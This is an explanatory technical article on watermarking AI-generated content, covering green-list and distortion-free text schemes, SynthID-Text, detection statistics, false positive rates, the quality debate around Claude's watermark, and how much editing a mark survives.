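# Watermarks in text, images and video, and how they compare with watermarks in a model's parameters

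## What is a watermark, and how does it differ from other ways of showing where content came from?

A digital watermark is a signal hidden in digital material so that people do not notice it but a program with the right information can find it. The word comes from papermaking. *SoK* (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), a survey of watermarking for AI-generated content, traces the practice to the 13th century, when paper mills fixed thin wire patterns to their moulds. The wire left a faint mark in each sheet that identified the mill. Currency printers later used such marks against counterfeiters, and in the 1990s engineers applied the idea to digital media, mainly to help rights holders trace copies.

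Text, images and video from generative AI models now often pass for human work, so the companies that run these models look for ways to recognise their output afterwards. A watermark used for this purpose does nearly the opposite of one on a banknote, as Susser, Thickstun and Vidan point out in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026). A banknote's watermark shows that the note is genuine, so it mainly has to be hard to forge. A watermark on AI output identifies the item as synthetic, and it mainly has to be hard to remove because the person holding the item may well want it gone.

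### Marks on content and marks on models

A watermark can be in content or in the model that produced it. A content watermark is a hidden, machine-detectable signal in a text, image or video that indicates its origin. A parameter watermark is in the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that are set during training and determine what the model produces. It is meant to show who owns the model, for instance after someone has copied it. A hybrid type is the weight-embedded output watermark, in which a developer changes the weights so that the model's ordinary outputs carry a content watermark.

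The phrase "model watermarking" has two senses. Zhao and colleagues, like most researchers, use it for a mark in the weights that protects the owner's intellectual property. In the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to complying with the marking rules of the EU's AI Act, it means a content watermark added to the output during inference, when the finished model is run. A company can do either kind of model watermarking without the other, so marking its weights does not by itself count towards following the Code.

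The Code contrasts its "model watermarking" with "post-hoc watermarking", which marks content after it has been made. Plainer terms are "in-generation watermark" and "post-hoc watermark". "Post-hoc" can still confuse readers, because researchers also use "post-hoc detection" to mean guessing content's origin from its style, without a watermark.

### The embedder, the key and the detector

A content watermark has three parts. The embedder is the program that adds the signal, either during or after generation. The key is a secret value, in effect a long random number, that determines the signal's pattern. The detector uses the key to check whether a piece of content contains the pattern. For an in-generation scheme with prompt $\pi$ and key $k$, the embedder produces content $x = \text{Watermark}_k(\pi)$, and $\text{Detect}_k(x)$ returns true or false.

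A watermark that gives only this yes-or-no answer is called a zero-bit watermark. Others carry a payload, a string of bits that a decoder can read. The payload might identify the model version or the user, or be a reference number for a fuller record stored elsewhere.

Many schemes use the same key to embed and detect watermarks, so anyone who can run the detector on their own machine can also produce marks. Designers therefore have to decide who gets access to the detector. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes private watermarks, which only a small group such as employees can check, from restricted ones, which selected outsiders such as journalists can check under licence, and from public ones.

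### Where a generator leaves room for a mark

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software uses these to draw one token at random, appends it and repeats. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability is on "Paris". After "She opened the door and saw", it is spread over many words. Entropy measures this spread. An in-generation text watermark uses the key to influence which of several acceptable tokens the software draws. The key has no effect where only one token is acceptable, which is why, as Susser and colleagues note, computer code typically carries a weaker mark than a story from the same system.

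Most image generators are diffusion models. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that these models learn to reverse a controlled process of adding noise. Many of them work on a latent, a compressed array of numbers that represents the picture. They start with a latent of random noise and remove the noise in steps, guided by the prompt. A separate network, the decoder, then expands the cleaned latent into pixels. Engineers can put a watermark in the starting noise, the decoder or the finished pixels. Many video generators also decode their frames from latents.

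Zhao and colleagues found in 2024 that practical text watermarks typically carried no more than a few bits, while images, audio and video had room for longer messages. A picture can carry more than a paragraph because it has far more details that can be varied freely.

### Properties that compete

The five most important properties of a watermark are invisibility, payload, robustness to editing, a low false positive rate and resistance to forgery. No scheme can maximise all five at once.

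Invisibility means that the mark does not noticeably change the content. A distortion-free text watermark meets a precise version of this requirement by leaving each token's probability unchanged when averaged over keys. This guarantee covers only a single response, so many responses produced under one key can still share a bias that no single response reveals. Zhao and colleagues describe an image watermark under which a model produces excellent pictures, but only of dogs. In schemes that do distort, a stronger signal is easier to detect after editing but moves the output further from what the model would otherwise have produced. For a given amount of distortion, each extra bit of payload leaves less signal to protect the others.

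A watermark is robust only to particular kinds of change. For example, it may survive compression but not rotation. No useful detector could withstand every change, because one possible change is to replace the content with something unrelated, and a detector that still reported the mark would be producing a false positive.

Robustness also conflicts with forgery resistance, though less obviously. Suppose someone takes a harmless watermarked paragraph from a model and changes a few words to make it defamatory. A robust detector still finds the mark, so the company that runs the model appears to have produced the defamation. As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues describe running two tests on the same watermark, a tolerant one to determine whether a model was involved and a strict one, which fails if anyone has changed the text, to hold the model's owner responsible. *Secure and Robust Watermarking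 for AI-generated Images* (2025) makes a related distinction between robustness, which means surviving limited distortion, and security, which depends on keeping the key secret and includes resistance to forgery.

### Detection as a statistical test

A detector measures how closely the content matches the pattern determined by the key. It then computes the p-value, which is the probability of a match at least that close if the content had nothing to do with the key. If the p-value is below a threshold fixed in advance, the detector reports a watermark.

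Suppose a detector checks 100 features of an image, each of which has an even chance of matching the key in an unmarked picture. Unmarked pictures then match on about 50. A threshold of 66 matches gives a false positive rate just under 0.1%, and a threshold of 74 lowers it to just under one in a million. But the higher threshold also misses more marked images. If editing has damaged a marked image so that each feature has only a 75% chance of matching, the detector still catches about 98% of such images at the lower threshold but only about 64% at the higher one. A claim that a watermark "survives" an edit is therefore hard to interpret without the false positive rate at which the researchers measured it.

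The formal definition, in Zhao and colleagues' version, says that a detector has a false positive rate of at most $\varepsilon$ if, for any fixed content $x$,

$$\Pr_k[\text{Detect}_k(x) = \text{true}] \le \varepsilon.$$

The probability is taken over the random choice of key and does not depend on the author, style or language of $x$, so a scheme that meets the definition cannot systematically flag one group of writers wrongly more often than others. The guarantee assumes that the key came first. With many existing schemes, a dishonest owner could take somebody else's picture and construct a key under which it tests positive. For some schemes, owners can rule this out by publishing a cryptographic commitment to the key beforehand.

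How small the rate has to be depends on how much material the detector will scan. Suppose a platform checks one billion images, none of them marked:

| False positive rate | False alarms in one billion unmarked images |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (one in a thousand) | 1,000,000 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1,000 |

Suppose there are also 100,000 marked images, and the detector catches 90% of them. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it makes 90,000 correct reports and a million false ones, so only about 8% of its reports are right. At a rate of one in a million, about 99% are right. A rate of 0.1% might still be adequate for a newsroom that checks a dozen pictures a week and treats a positive as a reason to look further.

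Finding no watermark is weaker evidence of where content came from than finding one. The content may be human work, or it may come from a generator that adds no watermark. It may also be too short or too predictable to hold a watermark, or editing may have removed the mark.

### Signed metadata, stored copies and guesses from style

Signed metadata keeps the record of origin beside the content instead of inside it. The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which grew out of projects at Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. It uses a manifest, a set of statements about how a file was created and edited and whether AI was involved. The camera or software that writes the manifest binds it cryptographically to the file and signs it, and a certificate identifies the signer. Anyone can check the signature without a secret key.

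That check gives an exact answer, while a watermark gives a statistical one, but it covers less than people often suppose. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the only security claims in the C2PA specifications are that checking software can detect tampering with the credentials and changes to certain bits of the file, with some positions excluded. Neither claim shows that the content is true, and Young and colleagues say that the rest depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer.

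A watermark should survive changes to a file, whereas a signature should break when someone alters it. Signed metadata has a greater weakness, which is that screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths strip it, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes. Viewers therefore can't infer anything from its absence. Susser and colleagues observe that viewers could treat missing metadata as suspicious only if honest material, including photographs from ordinary cameras, carried it too.

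Content fingerprinting adds nothing to the content. The provider computes a compact description of each output, often called a soft or perceptual hash, and stores it in a database. To check a picture, software computes the picture's hash and searches for a near match. Fingerprints can survive rescaling and recompression because small edits barely change the hash. But two different pictures can have matching hashes, so Young and colleagues recommend that a person review possible matches. This requires storing thumbnails as well as hashes, at considerable cost for large collections.

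Logging is similar to fingerprinting but simpler, and it suits text. The provider stores its output word for word and searches the archive. Zhao and colleagues object that it needs a lot of storage and cooperation between companies, that the archive could expose private conversations, and that logging cannot cover models that people download and run themselves.

Style-based classifiers need no cooperation from the provider. Some measure statistical regularities typical of machine output, and others learn the difference from examples of human and AI work. Unlike watermark detectors, they can flag material from generators that add no watermark, but they make too many errors. In 2024 Zhao and colleagues reported that published error rates typically did not fall below one in a thousand, the rate that produces a million false alarms in the example above, and that researchers had measured even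 those rates only on limited datasets. The rates are not guaranteed to hold for unfamiliar material, and AI output becomes harder to distinguish from human work as models improve. OpenAI withdrew its own text classifier because of its low accuracy. In June 2026 the European Commission's Code still described detection without prior marking as too immature to meet the AI Act's requirements.

What happens to the evidence depends on how the content travels:

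| Method | File copied unchanged | Image screenshotted | Text pasted as plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content watermark | Kept | Kept if the scheme tolerates rescaling and recompression | Kept if it lies in the choice of words; often lost if it lies in spacing or special characters |
| Signed metadata | Kept, though most uploads strip it | Lost | Lost |
| Content fingerprinting | Match remains | Match usually remains | Rarely used; providers log text instead |
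| Logging | Match remains | Needs image matching, or software that reads the text off the picture | Match remains until someone rewords the text |
| Style-based classifier | Unchanged | May weaken as fine detail changes | Wording remains; formatting clues go |

Plain text is the hardest case for signed metadata, because C2PA manifests can be attached only to structured files such as PDFs and Office documents, and a passage in a chat window or on a web page has no place to store one. For pictures and video, watermarks and signed metadata work well together. Young and colleagues favour a watermark that carries an identifier for a stored manifest. If an upload strips the metadata, the detector reads the identifier from the pixels, retrieves the manifest and checks its signature.

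## How is a watermark put into generated text?

Older text watermarks are edits to a finished document. A program might widen some of the spaces, insert Unicode characters that screens do not display, or replace words with synonyms according to a secret rule. Spacing and hidden characters disappear as soon as someone retypes the passage, and a synonym rule sometimes picks a word that doesn't fit. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, warn that such edits can leave noticeable artefacts. Newer schemes add the watermark while the model is writing, by changing how the software draws each token from the model's scores. The scores themselves stay the same, so the model needs no retraining.

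### Green lists

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, published the scheme that many later researchers build on or compare against. Before each token, the software does four things:

1. It feeds the key and the preceding token (or the last few tokens) into a hash function. The result looks like a random number, but the same input always gives the same result.
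2. It uses that number to shuffle the vocabulary and puts a fraction γ of it, often half, on a "green list". The other tokens are red.
3. It adds a constant δ to the model's score for every green token.
4. It converts the scores into probabilities in the usual way and draws a token.

Adding δ to a token's score multiplies its weight in the draw by $e^\delta$, which is about 7.4 when δ = 2. If the draw is between two equally likely tokens and only one is green, the green one gets an 88% chance. A red token that had a 99% chance before the bias still has at least a 93% chance after it. So the bias acts mostly where several tokens are plausible. Kirchenbauer and colleagues began with a stricter version that banned red tokens. It is very easy to detect, but it sometimes rules out "Obama" after "Barack".

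The lists change with the preceding text, so the model doesn't always favour the same words. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes a simpler variant in which one fixed green list serves as the key. The model then favours the same words in everything it writes, and someone who studied enough of its output could notice the pattern.

The detector needs the text and the key. It doesn't need the model or the prompt, because it can rebuild each green list from the tokens in front of it. It counts the green tokens, G, among the T tokens it checks. A writer who does not know the key should hit green a fraction γ of the time, and the z-score measures how far the count lies above that, in standard deviations:

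$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

In a passage of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, chance alone would give about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If 140 are green, z ≈ 5.7, and roughly one unmarked passage in a hundred million would score that high. Kirchenbauer and colleagues mostly used a threshold of z = 4, which corresponds to a false positive rate of about three in 100,000. A 200-token passage needs 129 green tokens to exceed it.

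They tested the scheme on OPT-1.3B, a small language model, by having it continue news articles for about 200 tokens. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the continuations contained about 160 green tokens on average, and the detector caught 98.4% of the texts at z = 4. With δ = 1 it caught only 77%. They report no false positives in those runs, but each run had only about 500 texts, far too few to check the theoretical rate of three in 100,000.

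The detector missed watermarked texts in which the next token was usually easy to predict. One continued an ice hockey report full of dates and time zones, and scored only z = 2.4. Another reproduced a footballer's quotation almost word for word from the model's training data, and scored z = −1.1, slightly below what chance would give.

The theory also assumes that each token is an independent test, which isn't true when text is repeated. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that says "Barack Obama" thirty times has thirty green tokens that all come from one random draw. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore count each repeated sequence only once.

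The number of preceding tokens to hash is a compromise. Hashing only one lets an attacker learn the lists by tabulating which words follow which. If many are hashed, edits damage the watermark more, because each changed word disturbs several later lists. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest hashing two or three for this simple version.

The green list lowers the quality of the text. Suppose only two words are possible, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and δ = 2. Averaged over all the ways the key could colour them, the second word's probability rises to about 0.43, and a larger δ would raise it further. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured the loss of quality as a rise in perplexity, which is higher when a second language model assigns the text a lower probability. They found a clear trade-off between perplexity and z-score when the software draws tokens at random.

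### Aaronson's rule

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already found a way to avoid that trade-off while working at OpenAI in the autumn of 2022. He first described it publicly that November, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. He never published a paper on it, but he gave the exact rule in a 2023 interview with the podcast AXRP.

A keyed function gives every candidate token $i$ a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1, which depends on the token and on the few tokens before it. The model gives the same token a probability $p_i$. The software then picks the token for which

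$$r_i^{1/p_i}$$

is largest. With the two words at 0.6 and 0.4, suppose the key gives them 0.5 and 0.7. The first word scores $0.5^{1/0.6} \approx 0.31$ and the second $0.7^{1/0.4} \approx 0.41$, so the software writes the second word. An unlikely token has a large exponent and wins only if its $r$ is very close to 1.

To anyone who cannot predict the $r$ values, this rule picks token $i$ with probability exactly $p_i$. Taking logarithms shows why. The token with the largest $r_i^{1/p_i}$ also has the smallest $-\ln(r_i)/p_i$. When $r_i$ is uniformly random, that quantity behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at an average rate of $p_i$. Among several such events, the chance that event $i$ comes first is its rate divided by the total rate. The rates here add up to one, so that chance is $p_i$, which is 0.4 for the second word in the example.

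The detector has only the text, so it cannot know what the probabilities were. It can recompute the $r$ value of each token that appears, though, and it adds up

$$\sum_t \ln\frac{1}{1-r_t}.$$

Each term averages 1 in unmarked text. In watermarked text, a term averages 1.5 where the model chose between two equally likely tokens, and still averages 1 where only one token was possible. The excess over 1 adds up over a long passage.

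Aaronson also proved how long the passage has to be. If $h$ is the average entropy per token and $\alpha$ the acceptable chance of error, the number of tokens grows in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{h^2}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

Halving the text's entropy quadruples the length needed to detect the watermark, while cutting the allowed error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million doubles it. A list of prime numbers, such as the first 200, would carry almost no signal however long it was. Aaronson said in the 2022 lecture that a prototype by the OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner needed a few hundred tokens for a reasonable signal.

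Under this rule, the same prompt always gets the same answer, because nothing random remains once the key and the text so far are fixed. To avoid this, Aaronson suggested mixing in some ordinary random draws, which weakens the mark. In *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) instead read the random numbers from a long secret list, starting each response at a random place in it. The detector looks for the stretch of the list that best lines up with the text.

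### Undetectable watermarks

A user who asks one question ten times and gets ten identical answers knows that something is unusual about the model. Aaronson's scheme is distortion-free for a single response, yet someone without the key can still discover it. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2024), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, set a stricter standard, borrowed from cryptography. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be any efficient algorithm that may send the model as many prompts as it has time for, choosing each one after reading the earlier answers, and that outputs 1 when it concludes that a watermark is present. A scheme is undetectable if, for every such $\mathcal{A}$,

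$$\left|\Pr[\mathcal{A}^{\text{Watermark}_k} = 1] - \Pr[\mathcal{A}^{\text{Model}} = 1]\right| \le \text{negl}(\lambda).$$

Here λ is a security parameter, roughly the length of the key, and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in λ. Nobody without the key can do noticeably better than guessing whether the model is watermarked. A scheme that meets this definition also can't lower the model's score on any practical benchmark, because that benchmark could then serve as $\mathcal{A}$ and detect the watermark.

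Christ and colleagues showed how to make a watermark that can't feasibly be detected without the key, assuming only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert, on which most of cryptography depends). The software begins each response with ordinary random draws, continuing until the opening is random enough that it will practically never occur again. It then uses that opening, together with the key, as the seed for the choices that follow. Because two responses practically never share a seed, they show no common bias. The detector has to find the opening intact, so later designers have used pseudorandom codes to tolerate edits.

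Most well-known schemes fail this standard. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) classifies the methods of Kirchenbauer, Aaronson and Kuditipudi as detectable. It also presents another undetectable scheme, whose security depends on the difficulty of solving certain noisy linear equations.

### SynthID-Text and the tournament

SynthID-Text, the scheme of Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind, lies between Aaronson's rule and full undetectability. Google uses it in its Gemini chatbot, and Anthropic and OpenAI began marking text in 2026. It chooses each token through a knockout tournament:

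1. The software hashes the key with the last four tokens to get a seed.
2. From the seed it derives $m$ functions, $g_1$ to $g_m$, one for each round. Each function gives every token in the vocabulary a value of 0 or 1.
3. It draws $2^m$ candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities. The same token can appear many times.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the one with the higher $g_1$ value goes through, and a fair coin decides ties.
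5. It pairs the winners again and compares their $g_2$ values, and so on, until one candidate is left. That token goes into the text.

One round with the two words from before shows the effect. The first has probability 0.6 and the second 0.4, and the key gives them the values 0 and 1. The software draws a pair. The second word wins whenever it appears in the pair at all, so it loses only if both draws are the first word, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Its probability has risen from 0.4 to 0.64. But the key is equally likely to produce any of four combinations:

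| Value of first word | Value of second word | Second word's probability after the round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| | Average | 0.40 |

The gains and losses cancel exactly only when each match has two candidates. With three, the same four cases give 0.40, 0.784, 0.064 and 0.40, which average 0.412 instead of 0.40. Dathathri and colleagues offer matches with more than two candidates as an optional "distortionary" setting, which makes the watermark stronger and the text somewhat worse.

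Later rounds work on the probabilities that earlier ones leave behind. If the second word enters round two at 0.64 and the key again favours it, it rises to 0.87. If the key favours the first word, it falls to 0.41. Each round uses up some of the entropy, so the later ones add less and less signal. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Taken literally, that would mean drawing more than a billion candidates for every token, but the software can get the same result by updating the list of probabilities once per round. For 0-or-1 values and two competitors, the update is

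$$p'(x) = p(x)\,\bigl(1 + g(x) - S\bigr),$$

where S is the total probability of all tokens with the value 1. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) writes the whole tournament in this way, as a chain of operations on the probabilities.

To check a text of T tokens, the detector recomputes the values and takes their mean:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{mT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} g_\ell(x_t, r_t),$$

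where $r_t$ is the seed at position $t$. Unmarked text averages 0.5. For the two words above, the winner of a single round has an average value of 0.62, while a token that the model was certain to write stays at 0.5.

Dathathri and colleagues compared the tournament with Aaronson's rule, often called Gumbel sampling, on several open-weight models with up to seven billion parameters. At equal text length, the tournament's watermark was easier to detect, mainly in low-entropy settings, and the difference was smaller when the model had more freedom in choosing words. Their main comparison allowed a false positive rate of 1%, which is low enough to rank two schemes but far too high for a university or a platform that screens millions of texts.

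A second, trained detector estimates the probability that a text carries the mark. *TextSeal* (2026), a later watermarking scheme, avoids this detector because the detector's accuracy fell sharply on kinds of text that differed from its training data. A plain z-score on the sum of the values needs no training and has a known false positive rate.

### What the tournament leaves visible

The seed depends on only the four preceding tokens, so it can recur. The key then favours the same tokens again, which in early schemes could make a model repeat itself in a loop. SynthID-Text records which four-token sequences it has used and doesn't watermark the token that follows a repeated one. It usually keeps this record for only one response. Averaged over keys, any single response is then as probable as it would be without a watermark, but different responses can still share a bias. Dathathri and colleagues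 acknowledge that answers to the same prompt become somewhat less varied, though the loss of variety is smaller than under Aaronson's rule. Keeping the record for longer would reduce this loss but weaken detection.

Outsiders can detect that shared bias. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes a test, designed for green-list schemes, that needs no key and only queries the model. In 100 runs on Gemma 7B, an open-weight Google model, with SynthID-Text enabled, the median p-value was 0.000. The test found no watermark in the Gemini 1.5 Flash API, which is consistent with Google's statement that it had deployed the watermark in the Gemini app and website. Detecting that a model uses a watermark isn't enough to check a particular essay for it, but it shows that a "distortion-free" watermark can still be detectable.

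Watermarking adds little computing time. On Gemma 7B, 30 rounds raised the time per token from 15.53 to 15.62 milliseconds, or 0.57%. Large services also speed up generation by having a small model propose several tokens, which the large model then accepts or rejects. Dathathri and colleagues give two ways to combine this with the watermark. One keeps the watermark at full strength but may slow generation, while the other preserves the speed but may make the watermark weaker.

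### Does a watermark make the writing worse?

To test whether watermarking affected how users rated answers, Google sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark. Users could give any answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Over about 20 million responses, the watermarked model's share of thumbs-up ratings was 0.01% higher and its share of thumbs-down ratings was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. Most people never press either button, so these shares must be based on well below 20 million ratings.

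Dathathri and colleagues also ran a smaller controlled study in which raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers from Gemma 7B to 3,000 questions side by side. The raters showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

In August 2026, Anthropic explained how it would mark text from its Claude models. The technology writer John Gruber attacked the plan in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026). Gruber argued that no two synonyms mean quite the same thing, giving the example of "He leaped at the chance" and "He jumped at the opportunity", so a tool that sometimes picks words to satisfy a secret key must sometimes pick worse ones. Gruber also dismissed the Gemini trial, arguing that nobody gives a thumbs-down because a chatbot wrote "bananas" where "pineapple" would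 have been slightly better.

Aaronson argued in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* that there had never been a best version of a response for the watermark to spoil. A model could produce many different responses, nearly all about equally good, and ordinary sampling already picks one of them at random. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, illustrates this with a short paragraph about the weather that has seven places where either of two words would do ("overcast" or "gray", "quiet" or "still"), and therefore 128 versions. A watermark settles which version appears, much as fixing the seed of a random number generator would. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares it to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi in place of dice. The players notice no difference, but someone who knows pi could later recognise that the rolls came from it.

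For a distortion-free scheme, this reply is correct, and it is stronger evidence than any survey. In the earlier example, the tournament raises the word's probability from 0.4 to 0.64 under some keys, as Gruber feared, but lowers it to 0.16 under just as many. Averaged over keys, the word is still chosen over the likelier one 40% of the time, as it would be in an ordinary draw. Every possible response also keeps its original probability when averaged over keys, so the average of any score that a reader might give to single responses is unchanged, however discerning the reader. Gruber is right that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a crude measure, but the trial gives some assurance that the deployed software behaves as the proof predicts.

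Part of the disagreement comes from confusing two families of schemes. Gruber explained the method in terms of green and red lists. A green list does change the average probabilities, so the complaint has force against that design. Anthropic, however, uses a version of SynthID-Text, which it says changes only the source of the randomness.

In Daring Fireball's *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text* (2026), Gruber accepted that models pick words partly at random, and that always picking the most likely word gives worse prose. But he objected that this randomness is meant to improve the writing, while the randomness in a watermark has another purpose. The purpose makes no difference to the reader if the words appear with the same frequencies. Gruber granted that watermarking might not reduce quality, but thought this highly unlikely and asked for examples.

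Anthropic wrote that code often has to be exact and so carries less of the mark. Gruber and 404 Media both took this as a sign that the company thinks words in prose are interchangeable. But the mechanism has no separate rule for code. The watermark would not change "grey" either if the model gave it as high a probability as it often gives the next token in a program.

The mathematical guarantee doesn't answer two of Gruber's objections. The first is that it covers only single responses, and a provider that uses one key for months slightly favors the same wording in all its users' responses. Someone who asks for twenty alternative slogans might get a less varied set, and neither the thumbs trial nor the side-by-side study would have detected that. The second is that only the key's owner can check the watermark, which would be true even if the prose were perfect.

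### Adding a payload

All these schemes indicate only whether a text is watermarked, but a text watermark can also carry other information, called a payload. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* deals with watermarks that trace a text to one of many users. Anthropic says that Claude's watermark carries no identifying information about users.

The simplest way to embed a message is to assign a separate key to each possible message and have the detector try them all. A ten-bit message would need 1,024 keys. Each extra key adds another chance of a false match, so to keep the overall false positive rate at one in a million, each test needs a rate of about one in a billion. The number of keys doubles with each added bit, so this method soon becomes impractical for longer messages.

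Designers can instead assign each position in the text to one bit of the payload and let that bit determine how the key is used there. For example, the generator can use $r$ when the bit is 0 and $1 - r$ when it is 1. If $r$ is uniformly random, so is $1 - r$, and the text stays distortion-free. For each bit, the decoder scores the assigned positions both ways and keeps the value that fits better. *MirrorMark* (2026) builds a multi-bit watermark on mirrored sampling, and *WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (2026) extends the tournament to carry a message.

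Encoding a message in a watermark requires longer text. A 200-token answer with a 20-bit payload has only ten tokens per bit, and some of those tokens will provide little evidence because the preceding text largely determined them. A detector may therefore identify the watermark with high confidence but still decode the message incorrectly.

### Schemes from 2025 and 2026

Much recent work keeps one of these ways of choosing tokens and improves the rest of the method. *BiMark* (2025) improves on the green list by using a coin flip to choose which part of the vocabulary is green, balancing the changes to token probabilities so that they cancel on average, and applying several such layers in turn, much as the tournament does.

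*TextSeal*, which still used SynthID-Text as its state-of-the-art baseline, presents a localised watermark, meant to work when only part of a document is marked. If the 200-token passage with 140 green tokens is pasted into an essay with 2,000 tokens of human writing, about half of them green by chance, the full text has about 1,140 green tokens out of 2,200. Its z-score is 1.7, down from 5.7 for the passage alone, and no sensible threshold would flag it. A detector that searches stretch by stretch can recover the original score, but it needs a somewhat higher threshold because it runs many tests.

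*Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) presents LUNA, a scheme based on the observation that languages differ in where they leave room for a mark. LUNA assumes that how much of the mark a position in the text can carry depends on how much grammatical choice the language allows there. Dathathri and colleagues had found that SynthID-Text performs consistently across languages, so any benefit from LUNA probably comes from using the available entropy better.

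Other designers attach the mark to meaning. SemStamp, for example, hashes a numerical summary of each sentence's meaning instead of its exact tokens (cited in Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir, 2026, *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models*). A paraphrase that keeps the meaning might then keep the mark. Aaronson long regarded this as the main open problem, and in 2026 he said recent attempts seemed to work, though without theoretical guarantees.

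### Marking a model from outside

Every scheme described so far needs access to the model's probabilities, or at least to the step that draws each token. A company that builds its product on someone else's model often has only an API, an interface that takes a prompt and returns finished text. It can still watermark the text by requesting several answers and using a key to decide which one to show.

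Yossef and colleagues analyse this approach in general and test it on images. The software requests N independent answers, scores each using a secret key and returns the one with the highest score. If the answers all differ, each is equally likely to be chosen when averaged over keys, so the choice introduces no distortion. If some answers match, the software groups them and picks a group by a version of Aaronson's rule, using the group's share of the N answers in place of the model's probability. It then returns a random member of that group. If all N answers match, the output carries no mark. Yossef and colleagues credit Bahri and Wieting with an earlier distortion-free method for text that needs only sampled output, and with observing that candidates with similar meanings may weaken the signal.

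Selection has a hard limit, which Yossef and colleagues prove:

$$\text{TPR} \le N \times \text{FPR}.$$

The returned answer is one of N candidates, so it can test positive only if at least one of them does. Each candidate is an ordinary unmarked answer, and its chance of testing positive is the false positive rate. So with 32 candidates and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector can catch at most 3.2% of marked answers. Yossef and colleagues therefore pool evidence from many outputs of one source, such as all the assignments a student hands in.

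For text, there is another way to raise the ceiling if the API can continue a partial answer. The software can choose among N versions of the first sentence, then among N versions of the second, and so on. Each round multiplies the ceiling by N, so with ten sentences and 32 candidates for each, the ceiling is too high to matter. But the company still has to pay for 32 versions of every sentence it shows.

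## How much editing does a text watermark survive?

Even in unedited text, detection depends on length and entropy, as Aaronson's formula shows. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can narrow their choices further. Detection rates measured on the small models of 2023 are therefore a poor guide to current chatbots.

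In the original green-list experiment, the detector caught 98.4% of marked 200-token texts from OPT-1.3B. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested an open-source version of SynthID-Text, in its distortion-free setting, on two newer models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They asked each model 500 open-ended questions and set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked answers. The detector caught only 39% of marked passages at 200 tokens, and at 400 tokens it caught 59% from Gemma and 56% from Llama.

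Those rates may understate what Google can achieve, because Nemecek and colleagues scored each text by the plain mean of its values rather than with the trained detector that Google also supplies. A better detector can make a large difference. The detector in *TextSeal* runs a small language model over the text to estimate how open each word choice was, and gives more weight to the open ones. On 400-token answers from the model Qwen 3.5-27B, this weighting lowered the median p-value from about one in 60,000 to about one in 1.6 million. In another test, a different model answered 6,000 questions in five languages, averaging about 150 tokens per answer, and TextSeal's detector caught 63.3% of the watermarked answers at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

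### A worked example

The earlier 200-token passage had 140 green tokens and z = 5.7. If someone replaces 30% of its tokens at random, and the hash uses one preceding token, the watermark survives at a given position only if both that token and the one before it are unchanged. The probability of this is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Tokens at those positions are still green 70% of the time, while tokens elsewhere are green 50% of the time. The expected green count therefore drops from 140 to about 120, and z falls to about 2.8, well below the usual threshold of 4.

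The edited passage keeps 49% of its excess green tokens. Because z grows with the square root of length, bringing z back to 5.7 would take about four times as much text (1/0.49²), edited in the same way. About 420 tokens would reach the threshold.

With four preceding tokens in the hash, five tokens in a row have to survive, and only 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of the scored positions stay intact. Now z is about 1, and recovering the original score would take some 35 times the text. In general, if an editor replaces a share $r$ of the tokens and the hash uses $h$ preceding ones,

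$$z_{\text{edited}} \approx (1-r)^{h+1}\, z.$$

For the same passage this gives:

| Tokens replaced | One fixed green list | One preceding token | Four preceding tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 10% | 5.1 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 30% | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
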